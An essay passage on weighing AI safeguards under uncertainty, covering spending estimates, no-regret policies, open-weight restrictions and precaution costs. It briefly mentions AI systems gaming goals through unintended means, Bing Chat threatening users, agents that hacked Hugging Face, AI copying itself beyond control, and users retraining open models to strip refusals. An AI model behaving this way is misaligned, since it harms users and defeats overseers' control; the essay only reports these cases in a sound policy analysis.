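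In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss a proposal along these lines from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock want governments to aggressively build up their capacity to govern AI, because AI might transform society within the next decade. According to the announcement of LawAI's *Radical Optionality*, governments should start early because this capacity would take years to build. Bullock (2026) accepts that he won't persuade people who are certain that the predictions are hype, but he thinks the argument is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who sees even a small chance that they will come true. That goes too far, because a small chance justifies only a small budget. Some of the proposed capacity, such as technical expertise in government, might pay for itself through other benefits,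 in which case the argument for it wouldn't depend on option value.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Strict limits could drive researchers abroad for good, and a licensing agency may be hard to abolish once firms have arranged their business around it. An advocate who counts the options AI development might close should also count those a safeguard might close. Lawyers sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from irreversibility than economists do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that because human extinction could not be undone, international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of it from AI. Option value measures only how much it is worth to keep a choice available.

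### Testing a policy against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works, such as planning a region's water supply decades ahead. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy against a very large number of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the policy does badly, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. People who disagree about which futures are likely can still agree on what would make a policy fail.

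Even done by hand, this calculation shows where the example is fragile. If the package's cost doubles to $4 billion, it is no longer a no-regret measure, and it breaks even only if the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent. This is a mild failure, and a cost estimate would help to rule it out. Strict limits can fail much more badly. If they cut the catastrophic loss by 50 per cent instead of 70, the probability of catastrophe needed to prefer them to the package rises from 20.2 to 33.7 per cent. If they cut it by only 30 per cent, the country loses $800 billion in a catastrophe under strict limits and $799 billion under the package. The package is then better whether or not a catastrophe happens, so no probability of catastrophe would justify choosing the limits over it.

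A sceptic could reasonably believe that strict limits would work that badly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting how many actors have powerful AI might make catastrophic risks worse, partly because many applications would then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. They want policymakers to prioritize robustness, meaning policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be false. This is close to Lempert's idea, but without the computer runs.

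Analysts who use the method often produce a policy that changes over time. In the example, a government might adopt the package now and prepare strict limits to impose if a specified sign of danger appears. Someone still has to decide which futures to test and how many failures to tolerate. Raising the number of catastrophic futures from a handful to hundreds will make the package look weak instead of excellent, so a sceptic should help to choose the futures.

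### Two estimates of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known attempt at this calculation for AI with realistic figures in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value that US agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per head of around $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people might be willing to give up 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year to remove it entirely. No amount of money would remove all of it, so the right amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

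In the model, people spend an amount x on reducing the risk over a period of some years, and at the end of it humanity either dies out or survives. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. For his main case Jones assumes a risk of 1 per cent over ten years, half of which money can remove. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He puts no value on future generations. The best level of spending then comes to 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The next table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

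| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| A fifth of the risk is removable, instead of half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| People also value a future population the size of today's | 29.5 |

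Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the runs it was at least 1 per cent, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount was far more than current spending.

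In a third of the runs, however, the best level of spending was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it. If the main case's other assumptions stay the same, Jones's approximate formula gives zero whenever the risk is below about 0.3 per cent. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent. Someone who shares their view can accept Jones's reasoning and still conclude that society should spend nothing. His paper is therefore a strong argument for people who already accept a risk of around 1 per cent. His figures for effectiveness are also assumptions, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. He doesn't say which safeguards the money would buy.

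Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, have particular measures in mind. They are responding to a problem within longtermism, the view that people today should be especially concerned with making humanity's distant future go well. Some longtermists argue that governments should prevent catastrophes because extinction would deprive enormous numbers of future people of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify the US government spending far more on preventing catastrophes than it does now, even if future generations count for nothing.

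Shulman and Thornley's proposals against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that together the proposals would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population of under nine billion, that would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately but gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion, about four-fifths of which would go to Americans who are already alive. On these figures, the proposals would break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1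 in 1,600.

About $300 billion of the cost is for defences against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI, so the result is less about AI than it may appear. That makes it easier for a sceptic about AI to accept. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley set aside the unprecedented catastrophes and justify the pandemic measures by COVID-19 alone, which one estimate says cost the United States $16 trillion in total. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century. If the measures cut the annual risk of another by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, they would be worth $32 billion a year and cost about $30 billion. This is close to a no-regret calculation because it includes no AI catastrophe, but the benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, and Shulman and Thornley assert the reduction of a fifth without demonstrating it.

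The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a five-billion-death catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. The sceptics' estimated risk of 0.12 per cent by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is roughly 1 in 6,400 per decade. The money would have to remove about a tenth of that risk, which a sceptic might accept is possible. The contrast with Jones comes from different assumptions about how effective the spending would be. In his main case, $400 billion would remove less than half of 1 per cent of the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect their proposals to remove at least 5 per cent of the risk they estimate, and they think a reduction five times as large is more realistic. Sceptics and advocates using either study could usefully spend less time on the probability of catastrophe and more on what a particular programme would achieve.

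### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Break-even probabilities, option values and both spending estimates are useful only to someone who has some idea how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound way to estimate that. In their 2024 essay, now at AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AI with large asteroids, whose risk astronomers can estimate because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to rely on judgement.

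A forecaster's past success doesn't help much in judging estimates of very small risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first would score better. So a person who says 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million can have an excellent record. This is a serious problem for Jones, whose main case starts at 1 per cent.

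Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe matters less for some decisions than for others. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. The catastrophe in the worked example is much milder than extinction, but these figures can still show how disagreement affects a choice. The original package is better than both inaction and strict limits at all three figures. Only the weaker package, with its threshold of 0.5 per cent, is worth adopting for the median expert but not for the median superforecaster, so the two sides would need a better estimate or a better package to agree on it.

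Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the other figures in such calculations are just as doubtful. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that it may be uncertain whether a policy would help or harm, as well as by how much. The threshold of 20.2 per cent is no more reliable than the assumption that strict limits cut the loss by 70 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The $100 billion cost of strict limits in the example does not account for this political objection, so an advocate would have to answer it separately.

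Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The original package meets that description. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. He added that someone who distrusts all the forecasts can't be confident that restricting AI would increase the danger. Both points are fair. The second means that Narayanan and Kapoor need independent evidence for their claim about restrictions, which they try to provide with their argument about dependence on a few models.

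Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, wrote the fullest reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024). He observes that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Where a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends the policy with the best worst-case outcome. This is the minimax rule that Savage criticised. In the example it leads to strict limits, although Tokson himself supported a California bill with basic safety requirements. His argument also assumes that the risk is nontrivial, which many sceptics deny.

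Tokson has a better argument against the claim that the estimates have no basis. He divides extinction into three stages: people build AI that is more capable than they are, they fail to align it, and it wipes them out. Each stage has some precedent, such as programs that beat people at chess, AI systems that found unintended ways to meet their goals, and species that died out after a more capable one arrived. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each stage and multiply the three. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the answer is still imprecise. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low.

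*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, by philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), uses almost no numbers. Chappell claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligent AI within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves their form open. His 1 per cent is the chance that the technology arrives, however, and the chance of catastrophe must be smaller. If superintelligence had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster, the combined probability would be 0.1 per cent. That is too low to justify even the weaker package in the example, though it could justify something cheaper, such as a modest research programme.

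A commenter on Chappell's post rejected the 1 per cent figure, arguing that current language models are not a step towards superintelligence and that the chance in any given decade is far lower. Chappell answered that giving something a 1 per cent chance is very different from predicting it, and that the present must rank among the greatest periods of progress in the history of computing. The commenter also argued that even a 1 per cent chance would not make safety research a good investment, because companies and governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. Chappell said he didn't know enough about the research to judge. To answer that objection, an advocate would have to name a project, give its price and explain how much of the risk it could remove.

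## Sorting safeguards by whether they help under both views

An advocate can judge any proposed safeguard by asking four questions.

1. Does it do good if AI is ordinary?
2. Does it do good if AI is dangerous?
3. Does it do harm under either view?
4. Can people undo it?

If AI is ordinary, it remains a tool that people can control, and it adds little to the risk of catastrophe. Safeguards can still do plenty of good, because people will still commit fraud, hack hospitals and try to make weapons. If AI is dangerous, the danger may be catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It is best to assess a safeguard against each separately, because it may help with only one. DNA screening, for example, would hinder a terrorist with a chatbot but would do little about an AI system that was copying itself onto other computers.

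The question about harm matters because some safeguards increase the danger if their supporters are wrong about AI. A government can weigh a high price against a large benefit, but a bigger budget won't fix a safeguard that does harm. The question about undoing matters because some mistakes are permanent. Laws are easier to reverse than the publication of a model, but harder to reverse than they seem. In LawAI's *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they doubt it would reverse a sweeping law against state regulation of AI, even if the law worked badly.

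### Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups

Narayanan and Kapoor did a version of this sorting in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They divide the policies that would build it into four groups:

- policies that protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
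- policies that prepare governments and researchers to act, such as funding for research on AI risks, transparency rules for companies that develop high-stakes systems, and more technical expertise in government
- direct protections, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers and other defenders to use AI
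- policies that spread AI and control over it more widely, such as open releases of models, broad access to AI for defence, and several competing regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret". Spreading AI more widely would help if AI is an ordinary technology, because no company or agency would have too much power and no single failure would affect everyone. But it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend cautiously pursuing policies that spread AI anyway, while governments prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

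That advice is sensible for most of the policies in the group. A government can merge two regulators or stop subsidising small AI companies. But developers lose control of a model's weights (the trained parameters) once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Open releases therefore need a stricter standard than the other policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice doesn't provide one.

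Calling the policies on democracy "no regret" is generous. Two people who agree about AI may still disagree about what a fair labour market is, and a policy can be bad even if the case for it doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI.

People who worry more about advanced AI have argued for resilience too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems get built, and how they spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also hinder beneficial uses. It recommends that societies reduce the harm they can expect from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper treats this as a complement to restrictions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly use resilience in place of them.

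### Two other lists and what they assume

Under Winter and Bullock's radical optionality, a government builds up its capacity to regulate AI before deciding whether to do so. Companies would report safety test results to a federal agency, and auditors would check whether each company had an adequate safety plan and followed it. The government would also test models itself, hire more experts than it needs now, and help companies protect their models from foreign spies. Winter and Bullock reject licensing and a ban on development for now, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. They cite, for example, a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete soon after it passed.

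This looks like a list of no-regret measures. Winter and Bullock describe the burden on companies as negligible, and say that one abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. But they assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

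A sceptic who expects AI to progress slowly will reject the first assumption, and without it the others give little reason to hurry. Winter and Bullock concede that if progress levels off and transformative AI is clearly not coming, their policies would mostly be redundant. So the list as a whole fails the strict no-regret test by their own account. It may not even be low-regret, since they would let governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount on it. An advocate talking to a sceptic should look for ordinary reasons to support each item separately.

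*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) starts from how little we know about AI's risks and doesn't assume that transformative AI is on the way. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. A lack of evidence may be a good reason to delay a ban, but the paper argues that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce evidence.

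Casper and colleagues list 15 policies of this kind, including government institutes that study AI, registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, and incident reports. Nine of the 15 require developers to document something. Companies otherwise have an incentive not to write dangers down, and lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design fault may help the other side in court. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare one developer's documents with another's, which would make a careless company easier to spot. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 allowed this.

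They call these policies "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that they make sense whichever risks turn out to be real. This is mostly right, but the policies make sense only if there is something important to find out and officials are willing to act differently once they know it. Casper and colleagues also appeal to the danger when they defend the extra paperwork of registering models, which they call practically negligible in comparison with the large-scale risks that AI might pose. Someone who doubts those risks would compare the paperwork with the ordinary benefits instead, and might find it less trivial.

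The three lists overlap a good deal, even though Casper and colleagues criticise Narayanan and Kapoor for arguing that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of AI risk. All three include incident reporting, transparency rules and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right, and complain that there is strikingly little research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI.

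### Nine measures compared

The table applies the four questions to particular measures. It leaves out how much each one costs.

| Measure | Good if AI is ordinary | Good if AI is dangerous | Possible harm | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Hinders attackers who work without AI and catches some accidents | Blocks a step that an AI-assisted attacker needs | Delays some legitimate research | Yes |
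| Incident reporting | Helps companies learn from each other's failures | Gives early warning | May expose weaknesses if reports leak | Yes, apart from information already published |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes negligence | Brings hidden dangers to officials' attention | May let employees take trade secrets | Yes |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Protects valuable property | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and hostile states | Secrecy may shut out independent researchers | Yes |
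| Independent evaluation | Finds faults and informs customers | Finds dangerous abilities | May give false reassurance | Yes |
| Defensive cybersecurity | Reduces everyday crime | Makes AI-assisted attacks harder | Some tools also help attackers | Mostly, but not the release of a tool |
| Licensing | Little, beyond weeding out some poor products | Can stop an unsafe release | Concentrates power and can be arbitrary | With difficulty, once firms have adapted |
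| Limits on open-weight models | Little | Keep dangerous abilities from some attackers, or delay them | Concentrate power and create single points of failure | Yes, but lost competitors may not return |
| Development pause | Little | Gives researchers and defenders time | Delays benefits and may help countries that don't pause | Yes, apart from the lost time |

Every measure in the table from screening to cybersecurity does some good under both views, but a measure's wording can decide whether a sceptic has any reason to want it. California's current AI law protects whistleblowers only if their job involves catastrophic risk and their disclosure concerns it, so it offers a sceptic little. Winter and Bullock favour a federal bill that would protect people who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This would cover a faulty medical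 system as well as a rogue AI system, so it would do much more good than California's law if AI is ordinary.

Sceptics can see the value of incident reporting in a case that put nobody in danger. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. The most useful details may be too sensitive to publish, so Winter and Bullock want companies to send those to an agency and publish only the rest.

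Independent evaluation can do harm if the tests are poor. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured how capable they were. An unsafe product could pass such a test. Advocates should therefore ask for evaluators who will also check the tests, and shouldn't present a pass as proof of safety.

Protecting model weights from theft also limits who can obtain powerful AI, but it is much less divisive than restricting open release because the owner wants the protection too. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, which the government could encourage by making them a condition of federal grants and contracts. A sceptic can support the standards as ordinary protection against industrial espionage.

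Defensive cybersecurity belongs partly with the no-regret measures and partly with the policies that spread AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual, including phishing emails, credit card fraud and malicious DNA designs. These would clearly be useful if AI is ordinary, as would better patching and rewards for people who report software flaws. Giving thousands of defenders the most powerful general models would help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses before criminals do, but someone who fears loss of control may see thousands of new ways for a dangerous system to escape.

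### Why licences, open-weight limits and pauses divide people

Licensing and limits on open-weight models are forms of nonproliferation, meaning they limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A development pause would go further by stopping everyone from building more powerful systems for a time. Nonproliferation often conflicts with resilience. If AI is dangerous, having only a few powerful systems may be safer, but if AI is an ordinary technology, people are safer when many companies and researchers have them.

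Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sets out the argument for restriction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* before rejecting it. AI that is good enough at coding and science could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, and some terrorist groups would want to do so. Open weights make this harder to prevent, because a company can cut off a dangerous user of a closed model but not someone who has their own copy. Developers can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but an essay on LessWrong points out that users can undo this fairly easily with further training.

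Restriction may also help against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if only a handful of actors had powerful AI, governments could monitor them. Withholding a model also leaves the option of releasing it later. The case for restriction is strongest for a model that could help a small group kill millions of people when no defence is ready.

People can also favour open release without believing that AI is harmless. If a few models dominate, an attacker could exploit their shared weaknesses everywhere at once, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on restriction may have no other defence. Restriction also leaves safety research to the few companies with full access to the models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI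 and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep advanced models from attackers may draw money and attention away from repairing the weak systems those attackers would target.

Restriction is also hard to enforce. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Just Security reports that Chinese firms have continued to release increasingly capable open models despite US export restrictions. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities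 from spreading might therefore have to control which models and research anyone could publish.

Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a precedent for openness. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. This is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because people can't be patched the way software can. They also admit that earlier changes in hacking were painful, and that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping websites.

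People made both arguments in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). When US officials considered restrictions, 235 companies signed a letter opposing limits on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the letter's warning that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, didn't sign. In a statement for the company, he denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a ban on large-scale distillation, which is training a model on a better one's answers.

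Both sides have something to gain from their position. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia sells chips to more customers if there are many small developers, and that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Kimi K3 doesn't settle the argument, because it trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A model can nearly match the leaders overall and still be well behind in the ability that matters for a particular danger, so the gap of a few months that Kapoor and Narayanan mention may not apply to every ability.

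Licensing has a further weakness if it applies only when a company releases a model. An article in Lawfare warns that some of the most serious future risks may come from systems that companies use internally. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a licence for their release would have come too late. A licence for training would come earlier, but officials would have to judge a system before it existed.

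A pause would give researchers time to study AI systems and defenders time to prepare, but only if nearly everyone stopped. Winter and Bullock expect that research would continue in authoritarian states. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and won't restrain AI. But a treaty that only slowed the spread would still have been useful, and supporters of a pause are asking for time.

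### Why splitting the difference can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromises such as a partial ban are unlikely to work when one side wants a ban and the other wants none. To see why, suppose that five open-weight models could each help someone to make a biological weapon, and a government manages to remove four of them. An attacker can still use the fifth, so the ban provides almost no protection. But researchers and small companies have lost four of their five models, and everyone who still wants an open model depends on the same one. Every removal adds to these losses, but most of the protection comes only when the last model is removed.

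The White House was reportedly considering something similar in July 2026. According to The Decoder, it favoured bans on specific Chinese models over a blanket ban. If such a ban only stops American companies from using a model, criminals can still download it. The ban might serve another purpose, such as reducing American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but then officials should defend it for that reason, not as protection against misuse.

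Some disputes are easier to settle by compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise is healthy in research funding, where a government can pay for work on both loss of control and criminal use of AI. Each project can produce useful results without the other.

The two sides can also agree to restrict a model for a limited time and use that time to prepare, since a restriction alone would only postpone the danger. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to strengthen their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they want governments to use any months gained to build resilience.

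Others would treat models differently according to how dangerous they are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends clear thresholds for open release, stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. Tiers would leave most harmless models open, which Amodei and the letter's signatories both say they want. But if a country ignored the tiers, a dangerous model released there would still be available to everyone.

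The two sides will also disagree again as soon as a model crosses the threshold. One side will want to withhold it, and the other will want hospitals and power companies to have it before criminals get something similar. A developer could give it to selected defenders first, but a leak becomes more likely with each defender added, and those left out have to face the same attacks without the model.

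## Counting what precautions cost

A safeguard that helps under both views of AI can still have costs and drawbacks that outweigh its ordinary benefits. A budget covers only the planned spending, and most safeguards have other drawbacks too.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Outside auditors or extra computing | The company or the taxpayer, and later perhaps the customer |
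| Staff time | Engineers write reports instead of fixing faults | The company and its users |
| Delay | A product arrives a month late | The company and the people waiting for the product |
| Refused legitimate requests | A filter blocks a vaccine researcher's question | The researcher, and eventually patients |
| Lost benefits | Nobody builds a useful medical tool | Patients who never hear of it |
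| Advantage to large firms | A start-up can't afford a fixed fee | The start-up, and customers with fewer suppliers |
| Attention taken from other risks | Health officials study chatbots instead of disease outbreaks | People exposed to the neglected risk |

The burdens near the top of the table lead to invoices and complaints, but those near the bottom are easier to miss because the people who bear them often don't know it.

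The cost of a delay is easy to exaggerate. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company pauses training and its next product, which would earn $200 million a month for two years, comes out a month late. If the product still sells for two years, the company receives the same money a month later. At 6 per cent annual interest, that wait costs it about $24 million, not the $200 million it may claim. If the product will become obsolete on a fixed date, the company does lose a month's earnings, but some customers will have bought from a rival, whose gain offsets part of the loss to the country. An estimate of what a pause cost should also include idle staff and computers, and the value users would have got from the product during the month they waited.

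### What a misuse filter costs

A misuse filter checks what people ask an AI system and what it answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous, such as help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic's researchers measured two drawbacks of such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Their filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

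The low average refusal rate could hide a heavy burden on a few people. If 50 of those conversations had been about microbiology and all 19 extra refusals had fallen among them, the filters would have blocked 38 per cent of them. The sample also included only users of the free and Pro versions, so it doesn't show how the filters would affect a drug company that builds its own tools on the model. On the other hand, some of the 19 extra refusals may have been justified.

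The computing power that the filters need depends on engineering, so it can fall. The researchers had already reduced it by building the filters from a smaller model. A successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), compared four versions. The one intended for everyday use starts with a linear probe, which checks the model's internal activity using very little computing power. Its second stage is a group of classifiers that needs more. This version was the most robust and computationally efficient of the four. The researchers measured its refusal rates on real traffic in the first week after release, which is better evidence than a forecast. Anthropic judged those rates acceptable, but people whose requests were wrongly refused might disagree.

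A sceptic who thinks chatbots add nothing to the risk of biological attack will see little ordinary benefit in a filter against it, so for that person the filter isn't a no-regret measure, however little it costs. A lower cost still helps the advocate's case, because it reduces the break-even probability.

### Home insulation that didn't pay for itself

Energy efficiency was the IPCC's main example of a measure worth taking even if the climate never warmed. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018), Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram tested part of that claim on the Weatherization Assistance Program, which pays for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in low-income Americans' homes. The programme pays only for improvements that an engineering model predicts will save more than they cost.

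The economists randomly chose about a quarter of roughly 30,000 Michigan households that seemed eligible and encouraged them to apply, with almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls. About 6 per cent of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with less than 1 per cent of the rest. Because the encouragement was random, the economists could estimate the effect of the work without bias from differences between households that were keen to apply and those that weren't.

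The work cost an average of $4,585 for households that took part because of the encouragement. The engineering model predicted energy savings of $9,810 over the improvements' lifetime, but the central estimate of the real savings was $2,349. The economists tried nine combinations of interest rate and lifetime, and the savings never covered more than 76 per cent of the cost. They found no clear sign that families were using the improvements to keep their homes warmer instead of saving energy. After they allowed for the benefits of less pollution, the average return was −7.8 per cent a year.

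Supporters of efficiency programmes criticised the study when an earlier version came out. Nadel (2016), in *Why Economists and Energy Efficiency Practitioners Need to Work Together*, wrote that the economists had obtained data on only 436 homes from the experimental group, too few for useful statistics, and had relied on a non-random comparison of other homes. This objection doesn't show that the programme was worth its cost, because in the 2018 version the experiment shows larger savings than the non-random comparison, but neither shows enough to cover the cost.

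The critics' complaint about repairs is stronger. NRDC's *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study* points out that the economists counted the cost of health and safety work, such as replacing a furnace that might leak carbon monoxide. Nobody expects such work to pay for itself in lower bills. But it would have to make up almost half of the $4,585 before the energy savings covered the rest.

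Critics also accused the economists of generalising too far. *Residential Energy Efficiency Works* (2015), a blog post from ACEEE, the efficiency group that Nadel headed, objects that they studied one programme in parts of one state and then drew conclusions about home efficiency in general. The objection is fair, since Nadel cites figures from hundreds of programmes in which low-income schemes cost 14.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour saved, compared with an average of 4.6 cents across all sectors. The study is therefore good evidence against this programme's forecasts but weak evidence against other measures, such as rebates for efficient appliances. Nadel accepts that the programme's energy audits overestimated the savings, and says that checking the audits against real energy bills can do much to fix this.

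The US Department of Energy, by contrast, found that the programme's benefits were four times its costs. The economists replied in E2e's *Are the Benefits to the Weatherization Assistance Program's Energy Efficiency Investments Four* that most of those benefits were unrelated to energy and that the department had valued them badly. They wrote that even by the department's own findings, the work cost more than the energy it saved was worth. An advocate could still defend the programme as a way to improve poor families' health, but would need good evidence that it does.

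### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, treated the price rise as a natural experiment because it resulted from the accident rather than from a change in people's need for heating. They found that as the price rose, people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather.

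In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell and colleagues compared these deaths with the toll of the accident itself. They put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation, although nobody had yet traced a death directly to radiation. When they extended their results to the whole country, they found that higher electricity prices had probably caused more deaths within four years than the accident.

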